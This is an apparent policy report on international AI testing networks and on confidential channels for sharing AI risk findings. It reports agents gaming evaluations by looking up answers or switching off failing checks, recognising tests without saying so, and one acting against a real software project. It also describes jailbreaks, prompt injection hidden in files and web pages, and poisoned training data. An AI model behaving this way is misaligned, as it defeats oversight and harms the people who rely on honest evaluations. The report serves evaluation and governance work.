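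Both institutes made a reasonable choice about how many attempts to count. An attacker who can keep retrying needs the model to succeed only once, while a company that leaves an agent unattended needs to know how often it succeeds. The two measures can differ substantially. When the US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, o1 solved 35% of 40 hacking tasks on an average attempt and 45% when one success in ten attempts was enough, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

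Identical settings do not remove all the variation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that a model's answers vary even at the lowest randomness setting. Two hosting companies may also run the same model with different input limits, or one may use a compressed version that performs worse.

### The Network and its change of name

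The Network's ten members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They later met in Paris, Vancouver and, in December 2025, San Diego. After the San Diego meeting, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name, and the United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* called this a "re-focus" on the science of measurement.

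The Network kept the same ten members after it was renamed, and it still had no power over any developer. Its testing had always focused on measurement, so the new name describes the work quite accurately. The stated purpose did change, at least for the US government. In 2024 it launched the Network to support "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". By February 2026 the American centre wanted the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and promised to keep advocating for US interests there, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

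The Network's output has also shifted from joint tests to written guidance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three joint exercises that the Network had published by October 2026. All three took place before the Network was renamed, and the United States did not take part in the last one.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
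| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Over 6,000 translated prompts covering five kinds of harm, in ten languages; two sets of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large | Singapore (all languages), with separate runs by Japan and Australia; United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
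| Agents, July 2025 | Several, with names withheld | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore (fraud and leaks), with variations by France and South Korea; United Kingdom, EU AI Office and Australia (hacking) |

### The pilot

The institutes knew that good models already scored close to the maximum on the pilot's maths and reading tests, but chose them to practise working together. All three gave Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Singapore's institute still measured Llama's maths score at 89.9%, against 94.8% for the United Kingdom's and 96.4% for the United States' (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

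The teams then shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. The correction raised Singapore's score to 96.2%, removing about three-fifths of the errors Singapore's team had first counted against the model.

In the reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined detailed instructions. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with the United Kingdom's basic instructions and no examples. The American score is closer to the model's best performance, and the British score is closer to what a user gets from a plain question. An official who saw 82.7 for one model and 73.3 for another might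 think the first was more capable, even if only the prompts differed.

Only the US institute ran the third test. Llama did better in English than in any other language, and far better than in Yoruba or Swahili. The institute had written all the sample reasoning in English, which may have contributed to the gap, so the members wanted native speakers to help with later tests.

### Ten languages

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages, and reviewers from several institutes judged whether each response was safe and relevant. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the full report by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), reports that reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly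 below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it.

Both models were weaker in some areas than their average scores suggest. They were worst at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response to only about half of these prompts. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored about 14 points lower.

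The institutes also compared the human reviewers' ratings with those of a third model acting as judge. The ratings differed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. The judge often accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, so a test that relies on such a judge will miss some failures.

Translation caused other problems. Canadian reviewers noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright abuse in Canada, where the poem had been out of copyright since 2016. The results also came from a single run per language, and most languages had few reviewers.

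Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on their prompts for the cybersecurity tests in advance. This sped up the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The summary also cautions that the exercise does not show whether any model is safe or appropriate to release.

### Agents

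The third exercise was the largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In the first, two models acted as agents with simulated tools. Some tasks were direct requests to do harm. Others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent had to read. A third group consisted of innocent but risky requests, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

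The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one averaged 23%. In the chat exercise, the best results had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Seah and colleagues think it may mean that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

With a pass rate of 46%, the agent failed 54% of its tasks, but some of those failures were harmless requests that it refused or could not carry out, rather than dangerous actions. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended this way. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers suspected that this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. They expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

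Grading was harder than in the chat exercise. One judge model disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send medical data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some translated tools broke because a name had changed in the task but not in the code.

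A few agents also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One made up personal details for a false identity application and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. More realistic tools would make agents less likely to notice the simulation, but simulated tools cannot harm anyone outside the test. This advantage became more obvious in July 2026, when an agent in a UK AISI test acted against a real software project.

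In the second part, the institutes gave two openly released models 40 hard hacking tasks from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier ones from another called InterCode. They then changed one setting at a time:

- The benchmark made the biggest difference. In one set of runs, the better model solved about 68% of the InterCode tasks and 11% of the Cybench tasks.
- New prompts had no significant effect overall, and neither did taking away a tool. Without the Python tool, for example, the agents ran Python from the command line instead.
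- More randomness made one model clearly worse and left the other almost unchanged.
- Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes.
- Running ten attempts instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty. But around half of the InterCode tasks were solved on some attempts and not on others, so counting any success would have raised the scores considerably.

Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the token result may not apply to stronger models. The Network's 2026 guidance cites later UK AISI research in which larger token budgets did raise success rates on cyber tasks. A government that still uses a token limit it set in 2025 could therefore be underestimating what today's agents can do.

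The testers also made mistakes. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A more capable agent could have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

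Adan and colleagues examined the records of all three exercises to see what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and wrote the grading guides. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted this arrangement, and dividing the work saves money. But an institute that has never run the models may be unable to repeat a test when it doubts the result, and then it has to rely on the lead institute's findings.

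### British and American tests before release

The institutes did not name any unreleased models among those tested in the Network's exercises, but the British and American institutes tested unreleased models together in 2024. UK AISI had already tested Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute. That autumn, both institutes tested the upgraded version and then OpenAI's o1.

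The institutes ran "separate but complementary" joint tests rather than repeating each other's work. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The scores in brackets are for the best older model that the institute tested for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking tasks | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
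| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Sonnet did slightly worse than the best older model on the American hacking tasks but better on the British ones, while o1 did better on the American tasks and worse on the British ones. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The technical report also gives o1's score on the British apprentice tasks as 46%, not 36%, which would put it level with the older model. Because the institutes used different tasks, the results cannot show whether they would have agreed on the same test.

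Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards, and the American institute did so in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public. The American institute published its biology results, but the British institute chose not to. In the American tests, Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts on biology research questions, but sometimes beat them when it could use specialised software.

The institutes had little time in both cases. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, so they rewrote prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, which is another reason to treat the scores as low estimates.

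The two institutes still work together on testing methods. In 2026 they published a paper on analysing test logs, and the Network's guidance refers evaluators to it. Both also look for weaknesses in developers' safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one business day. OpenAI also reported that UK AISI had been testing its protections against biological misuse.

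### The 2026 guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and fit prompts and settings to that purpose. They should check their results for errors, state how uncertain they are, and consider other languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow.

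The members left five questions open:

1. Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm?
2. What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
3. Which details should they publish, and which should they withhold?
4. How flexible should report templates be?
5. How should they test a whole AI system, and not only the model inside it?

The best practice document followed in July. It covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another model grades the answers, and is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Its guidance on prompts resolves the puzzle from the pilot's reading test. Evaluators should always grade every model the same way. They should also use the same prompts if they want to see how a particular prompt performs, but they may vary the prompts to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that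 suits one model may make another perform worse.

Tailoring prompts tempts evaluators to keep adjusting them until the score looks good. The document therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, refine their prompts on roughly 70 to 80% of the rest, and save the remainder for the final score. The document counts tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score among the most common and serious mistakes.

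Evaluators should also keep full logs, record whether safeguards were on, and check automatic graders against human judgement. Logs can reveal cheating, such as a model that looks up the answers online or switches off a check that it is failing. They can also show a model stating that it is being tested. However, a model may recognise a test without saying so, and nobody yet has a good way to measure such unstated recognition.

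The members could agree on this much partly because the document leaves out the hardest subjects. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task, or how to interpret results. These subjects matter most for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Several members have published their own papers on the open questions. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to work out which decision a test will inform, then start with a quick version. Canada's institute supports openness about methods but would withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. UK AISI says agents are next on the Network's list.

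### Whether the tests changed any release

No published evidence shows that joint testing delayed or stopped a release. The Network's first two exercises could not have done so, because anyone could already download the models. The agent exercise was also about methods. The British and American institutes did give their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but their published summaries record no changes the companies made in response. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet even though both institutes had broken through the safeguards they tested. In the o1 report, the institutes said that their results did not indicate whether the model was safe or appropriate for release.

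That is a fair description of the institutes' role, since the developer decides whether to release a model. The number of models tested is therefore a poor measure of how much the tests have improved safety. The fixes to ChatGPT agent are better evidence of a benefit, and they suggest that institutes can improve a product more easily than they can delay or prevent its release.

The exercises give some support for accepting another country's results, but only for simple tests. The American and Singaporean teams used a public model and shared everything, and their scores on the maths questions were 0.2 points apart after they compared their code. Doing the same with a secret biological test on an unreleased agent would be much harder, and the Network has not published an attempt.

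### Testing by permission

Critics object that the institutes can test unreleased models only if developers let them. A developer can refuse, allow only a few days of testing, or provide a version that hides what the model can do. The effective altruism forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* makes this complaint about the first British test of that model. The post infers that UK AISI had only the shallowest kind of access and notes that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. An evaluator with shallow access may miss abilities that users later discover. In *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) asked whether the new cooperation would suffer because Britain seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to hand over their models.

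Dependence can also influence what testers report. Adan and colleagues draw on research arguing that people who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access, even if nobody censors them. There is no sign that this happened in the British and American tests, and the institutes reported the failed safeguards plainly. But outsiders would have trouble detecting such pressure, because they see only what the institutes publish.

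Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that testers need skill and developers' trust before testing becomes mandatory. If a law had forced Meta to submit Llama in 2024, three governments would have got three different maths scores. Developers may also share more with testers who have proved they can keep secrets and find real flaws. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) adds that evaluations give officials a shared language for AI safety, which has helped governments reach cooperation agreements.

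This argument was good in 2024, when the institutes were new, but it is weaker now that they have several years of practice. It also never accounted for developers who refuse access. Voluntary access works best with companies that want to be tested, and they may not be the ones that most need it.

Governments can take part in joint testing and also have the legal power to demand access to models. The EU AI Office ran hacking tests with the British and Australian institutes in the summer of 2025, which gave it some experience with agents a year before it gained that power. Other institutes would benefit from what it finds using the power only if confidentiality rules allow the office to share it.

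## Confidential channels for sharing risk findings

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have a confidentiality arrangement. Developers and national AI institutes set similar conditions. Before they share a dangerous finding, they want to know who will see it and what those people may do with it. Members of a trusted channel agree on these terms in advance so that they don't have to negotiate them while the danger continues.

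### From discovery to feedback

In the earlier hypothetical water case, a model finds an unknown flaw in a controller and writes a working attack on it. The developer's testers discover this, and at first only the developer can decide whether to tell anyone else. Developers may also choose not to look for such risks. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, acknowledged in 2025 that disclosure rules could give companies a reason to avoid discovering risks.

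The developer then grades how sensitive the finding is. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the six levels METR uses for its own information. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. If the developer grades the water finding too low, the attack may spread, but if the grade is too high, the engineers who could repair the controller may never see the finding. A company may also be tempted to call a result dangerous when it is mainly embarrassing.

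Next, the developer removes details that most recipients don't need, such as the attack code. Intelligence agencies do something similar with a "tear line", below which they write a less secret version that more people may read. Recipients can't check or act on a warning with too little detail. But even naming the controller is risky, since a criminal could use a similar model to find the same flaw in it.

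The developer chooses the first recipients, and an institute that receives the report may choose more. The channel fails at this step if no office is responsible for receiving such findings. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies, warns about this and about the opposite mistake of flooding people with reports they can't use. Each extra recipient also gives thieves another target. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

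The sender also needs a secure way to get the finding to the recipient. But if a government puts the warning on a classified network, a water engineer who needs it may not have the security clearance to read it.

After sharing a finding, the sender depends largely on the recipient's honesty. A competitor that receives the attack to test its own safeguards could also use it to train a model that is better at hacking, and the sender would probably never know. Recipients should report back on whether they reproduced the attack, what they fixed and who is still exposed. This step is easy to skip once the urgent work is over, but without it the sender can't correct a false alarm or learn that the grade was wrong. OpenAI gave useful feedback of this kind when it reported fixing the two flaws that the American centre had found in ChatGPT agent.

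### Labels, contracts and legal protection

The simplest tool for controlling who sees a finding is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that cybersecurity teams put on messages and documents. A British government body created it in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines the labels as follows:

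| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

In the water case, the developer could send the attack code to the manufacturer as AMBER+STRICT and the controller's name to national cybersecurity agencies as AMBER. For a team with national responsibilities, "clients" includes the organisations it serves, so an agency could warn its utilities without asking the developer for further permission. The developer could label the general finding, that models can now attack industrial controllers, as GREEN.

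TLP has no penalties. It also doesn't override freedom of information laws, so an official might have to release a document whatever its label. The labels restrict only who sees the information, so a company could keep an AMBER report to its own staff and still use it to build a better model, unless the sender adds a rule against that.

A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows needs the source's explicit permission. Intelligence agencies call this originator control and apply it more strictly, so a country can't pass one ally's secret to another without asking. Sources share more when they keep this control, but it can cause delays in an emergency. If a British institute holds an American finding about a utility in Kenya, it may have to wait for the US government's permission before warning the Kenyan government. Britain and the United States could avoid the delay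 by agreeing beforehand that either may send a basic warning when lives are at risk.

Vetting adds some protection before a finding is shared, and non-disclosure agreements add some afterwards. Vetting can include security clearances and checks on a person's financial ties. In a non-disclosure agreement, the recipient promises secrecy, and the sender can sue or expel a recipient who breaks that promise. Microsoft has long used both in a programme that gives security companies early details of flaws in its software. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its agreement. A contract is little help, however, if the law in the recipient's country obliges it to pass the secret on. In 2025, after hackers exploited a flaw in its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government,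 including China. Those members now get a written description instead.

The sender may need protection too, because regulators could act on a flaw that a company admits to, and customers could sue over it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure when they share signs of cyberattacks under its rules. The act lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress temporarily renewed it. It was written for cyber threats, so evidence that a model helps novices grow a pathogen would not clearly qualify.

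In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up councils called ANCHOR-CI, in which government and industry discuss threats to critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the charter leaves out the liability protection that participants had under the previous arrangement. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said executives had relied on that protection to talk candidly about their weaknesses.

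Antitrust law also limits competitors, forbidding them to coordinate on matters such as prices and output. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, so one developer can warn another about an attack on its safeguards with fairly little legal risk. Agreeing that neither will release a model until both have fixed the problem is legally riskier, even though it might be safer for everyone else. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law in his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole 2026).

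The Frontier Model Forum also argues that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would share less if it did. This is reasonable for early and uncertain warnings, but it would be a bad rule if it let a company avoid reporting a serious event by sharing it with competitors first. A duty to report should therefore depend on what happened, regardless of where the company discussed it.

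### What developers share with each other

The Forum runs the best-documented channel between frontier developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or training data that an attacker has poisoned
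- threats to the models, such as a group that is trying to break in and the methods it uses
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act on its own

Recipients may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes. For example, a company may use a rival's report of a jailbreak to test its own model or to create training data that fixes the same weakness. This goes further than TLP, which has no rules on use. But the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it, as noted in a comment in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

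The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had used the channel to exchange security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used the results to develop tests for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gave no examples, number of reports or breakdown of who had contributed. These accounts are good evidence that the companies share information, but because the companies are describing their own success, the accounts only weakly support conclusions about how much sharing improves safety.

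In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting attempts by Chinese developers to copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing article. The copying method, distillation, trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole argues that this is a safety problem because the copy gains the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation is also a commercial problem for the three companies, which may explain why they cooperated so readily.

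When the agreement began, only members could use it, which left out xAI and every Chinese developer. In its February update, the Forum said it planned a trial with other frontier companies and would set up channels with governments "as needed". Governments still have to ask the six companies to find out what they have told each other.

### What governments share

The United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024, the first agreement between national AI institutes. They promised to share information about the capabilities and risks of models, develop common testing methods, run at least one joint test on a public model and consider exchanging staff. The memorandum created no enforceable duties. The United Kingdom later made similar arrangements with Canada and Singapore.

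The British and American institutes soon used their channel, when UK AISI shared its results for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is the clearest public evidence that a sensitive finding about an unreleased model has been shared between countries through such a channel. Neither government has published what the Americans did with the results.

In a broader technology deal in September 2025, both countries promised that their institutes would continue to work together on measurement and on understanding advanced models, and to exchange staff. By December, newspapers were reporting that the United States had suspended the deal over unrelated trade disputes. The institutes could keep working together in the meantime, but sharing a finding about a dangerous model should not depend on trade negotiations.

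The US government also receives findings directly from developers. Meserole testified in June 2026 that many developers have voluntary channels with the government, including through the centre at NIST. Under a January 2025 policy, CISA invites companies to report AI-related cyber incidents and flaws, and explains how it handles these reports. The process is also meant to connect international partners (CISA, 2025).

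A planned American centre for AI threats has moved more slowly. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Companies in one industry use an ISAC to exchange warnings with each other and the government. At an event in February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he also said the administration wanted to "get that relationship right". A different organisation had already launched under the name AI-ISAC, according to its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025).

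Some of the people who would use the new centre doubt that they need it. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's existing body, IT-ISAC, argued for using the channels already in place. Meserole agreed that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting a new institution. Both speak for organisations that already run such channels. Still, a water utility that belongs to one sharing body may be better off getting AI warnings there than joining a second. The argument is weaker for biological risks and loss of control, which fall outside the usual work of a cybersecurity body.

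Governments could also share findings through intelligence alliances. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared secrets for decades as the Five Eyes, so they already have cleared staff, secure networks and rules on originator control. Their cybersecurity agencies published joint guidance on deploying AI securely in April 2024, which shows that they work together on AI, but outsiders would not be able to see any exchange of secret findings about particular models. Even these allies can lose trust in each other. In 2017, British police stopped sharing evidence on the Manchester bombing with the United States for about a day after American newspapers published leaked material.

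The intelligence alliance is suited to sharing findings about hostile states, but it excludes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, which all belong to the Network. Scientists at a civilian institute may also lack the clearance to read findings that their own country's intelligence agencies have received.

### Who contributes and who only receives

Experience in cybersecurity suggests that many members of a large sharing scheme will contribute little. In 2016 the US government opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that distributes machine-readable signs of attacks, such as malicious web addresses. By mid-2018 about 190 organisations outside the federal government had signed up, but press reports found that only six were contributing any. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security later found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and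 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

These figures fit the free-rider problem, since a company gets the warnings whether or not it sends any. Companies already had legal protection, so a lack of it was not the main obstacle. The scheme can still work when some participants only receive warnings. A small water utility, for example, has few discoveries to share, and the scheme does its job if a warning reaches the utility in time. The heavy dependence on one contributor is more worrying, because a frontier AI channel would also rely on a handful of developers. If one of them left, the others might lose most of what they learn about a class of models.

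A group of only six companies has some advantages here, because members can see who is contributing and will need each other's help again. The Forum could show whether this works by publishing the number of reports shared each year and the number of members that contributed them, without revealing their contents.

### What rivals can safely tell each other

Governments that distrust each other can use a channel too, if they choose carefully what goes through it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers in such cooperation. It could make the most advanced AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then examine four areas of research:

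| Area | Why it could be safe to share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI | It mostly confirms what both sides already know, so it rarely improves a model | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware or security, and a hidden backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident standards | They put existing shared knowledge into an agreed form | Countries may push standards that favour their own companies |
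| Infrastructure, such as testing software and shared computers | General testing software exposes little | A rival could tamper with it or use the computers to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Measuring a model does not directly improve it | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance also make it more useful, and tests of cyber skills may expose national secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out the harder two. The same category can contain both safe and dangerous findings. For example, evaluations include tests of whether a model gives biased answers and tests of whether it can design pathogens.

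The same reasoning can also sort individual findings by how risky they are to share. Definitions, incident report forms and statistical methods carry the least risk. Rival countries can also tell each other that a common kind of safeguard has failed, if they leave out how to break it. A jailbreak that works on both countries' models is a harder case, because each side could fix its own model and use the method against the other's. Attack code, steps for making a pathogen and techniques for getting more out of a model are among the most dangerous findings to share.

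A government can tell another that a model has reached a certain capability level without revealing dangerous technical details. This warns the other government about a danger that its own developers may soon create, but it also reveals how close the race is. Models of AI races suggest that this knowledge can lead both sides to cut corners. The reporting country could reduce this problem by saying that "current frontier models" have the ability, without naming the developer or the date.

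A government can sometimes share a protection without sharing the dangerous knowledge behind it. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and neither country wanted the other to have an accidental nuclear explosion. Software repairs are harder to share safely, because a skilled attacker can often work out the flaw by studying the repair. If the water controller were in use in both the United States and China, each would still have a strong reason to tell the other to install the update quickly.

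### The METR redactions

Even when a channel works as its members intended, the public may be unable to check the result. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent more than eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure close to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

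In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of research bottlenecks.

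METR had been more comfortable with earlier redactions, finding those in a previous Anthropic risk report justified on balance (METR, 2025). In a March 2026 review, it counted only five redactions and thought the four made to protect intellectual property were correctly labelled (METR, 2026). METR judges redactions by their scope, the reasons given, whether they fairly balance the interests of the company and society, and whether they affect its disagreements with the report.

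The change is partly due to the subject. In the water case, a developer can prove to a few experts that an attack works and then publish the general conclusion. When the risk is that AI research is speeding up, the best evidence is a description of how the company does its research, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. Publishing it could speed up the race. Anthropic's argument is therefore serious, even though it also protects the company's profits.

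Other omissions are harder to justify on those grounds. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have published its uncertainty about the factor of two without showing competitors how to speed up their own research.

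Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead, and there are reasons for both trust and caution. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny also notes that METR acknowledged it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced the process of an earlier project with several companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That process let companies leave silently.

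Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in November for METR's full, unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland accepted that secrecy "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing material do not prevent a company from showing it privately to a committee (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

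Byrne is right that there are options between publication and total secrecy. Anthropic also has some reason to worry, because in 2018 a Commons committee published Facebook documents that an American court had sealed. The two sides could agree to let a few members, or UK AISI technical staff acting for them, read the report in a secure room without taking copies. Those readers could then tell parliament whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusion.

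### What confidentiality is worth

The case for confidential channels is strongest when a warning describes a flaw that someone can fix. A manufacturer that hears about the flaw before criminals do can repair it, and a second developer can fix the same flaw without having to find it first. Institutes also save time if they don't have to repeat each other's tests. Publishing everything immediately would lose much of this advantage, especially for water systems and hospitals that take months to update.

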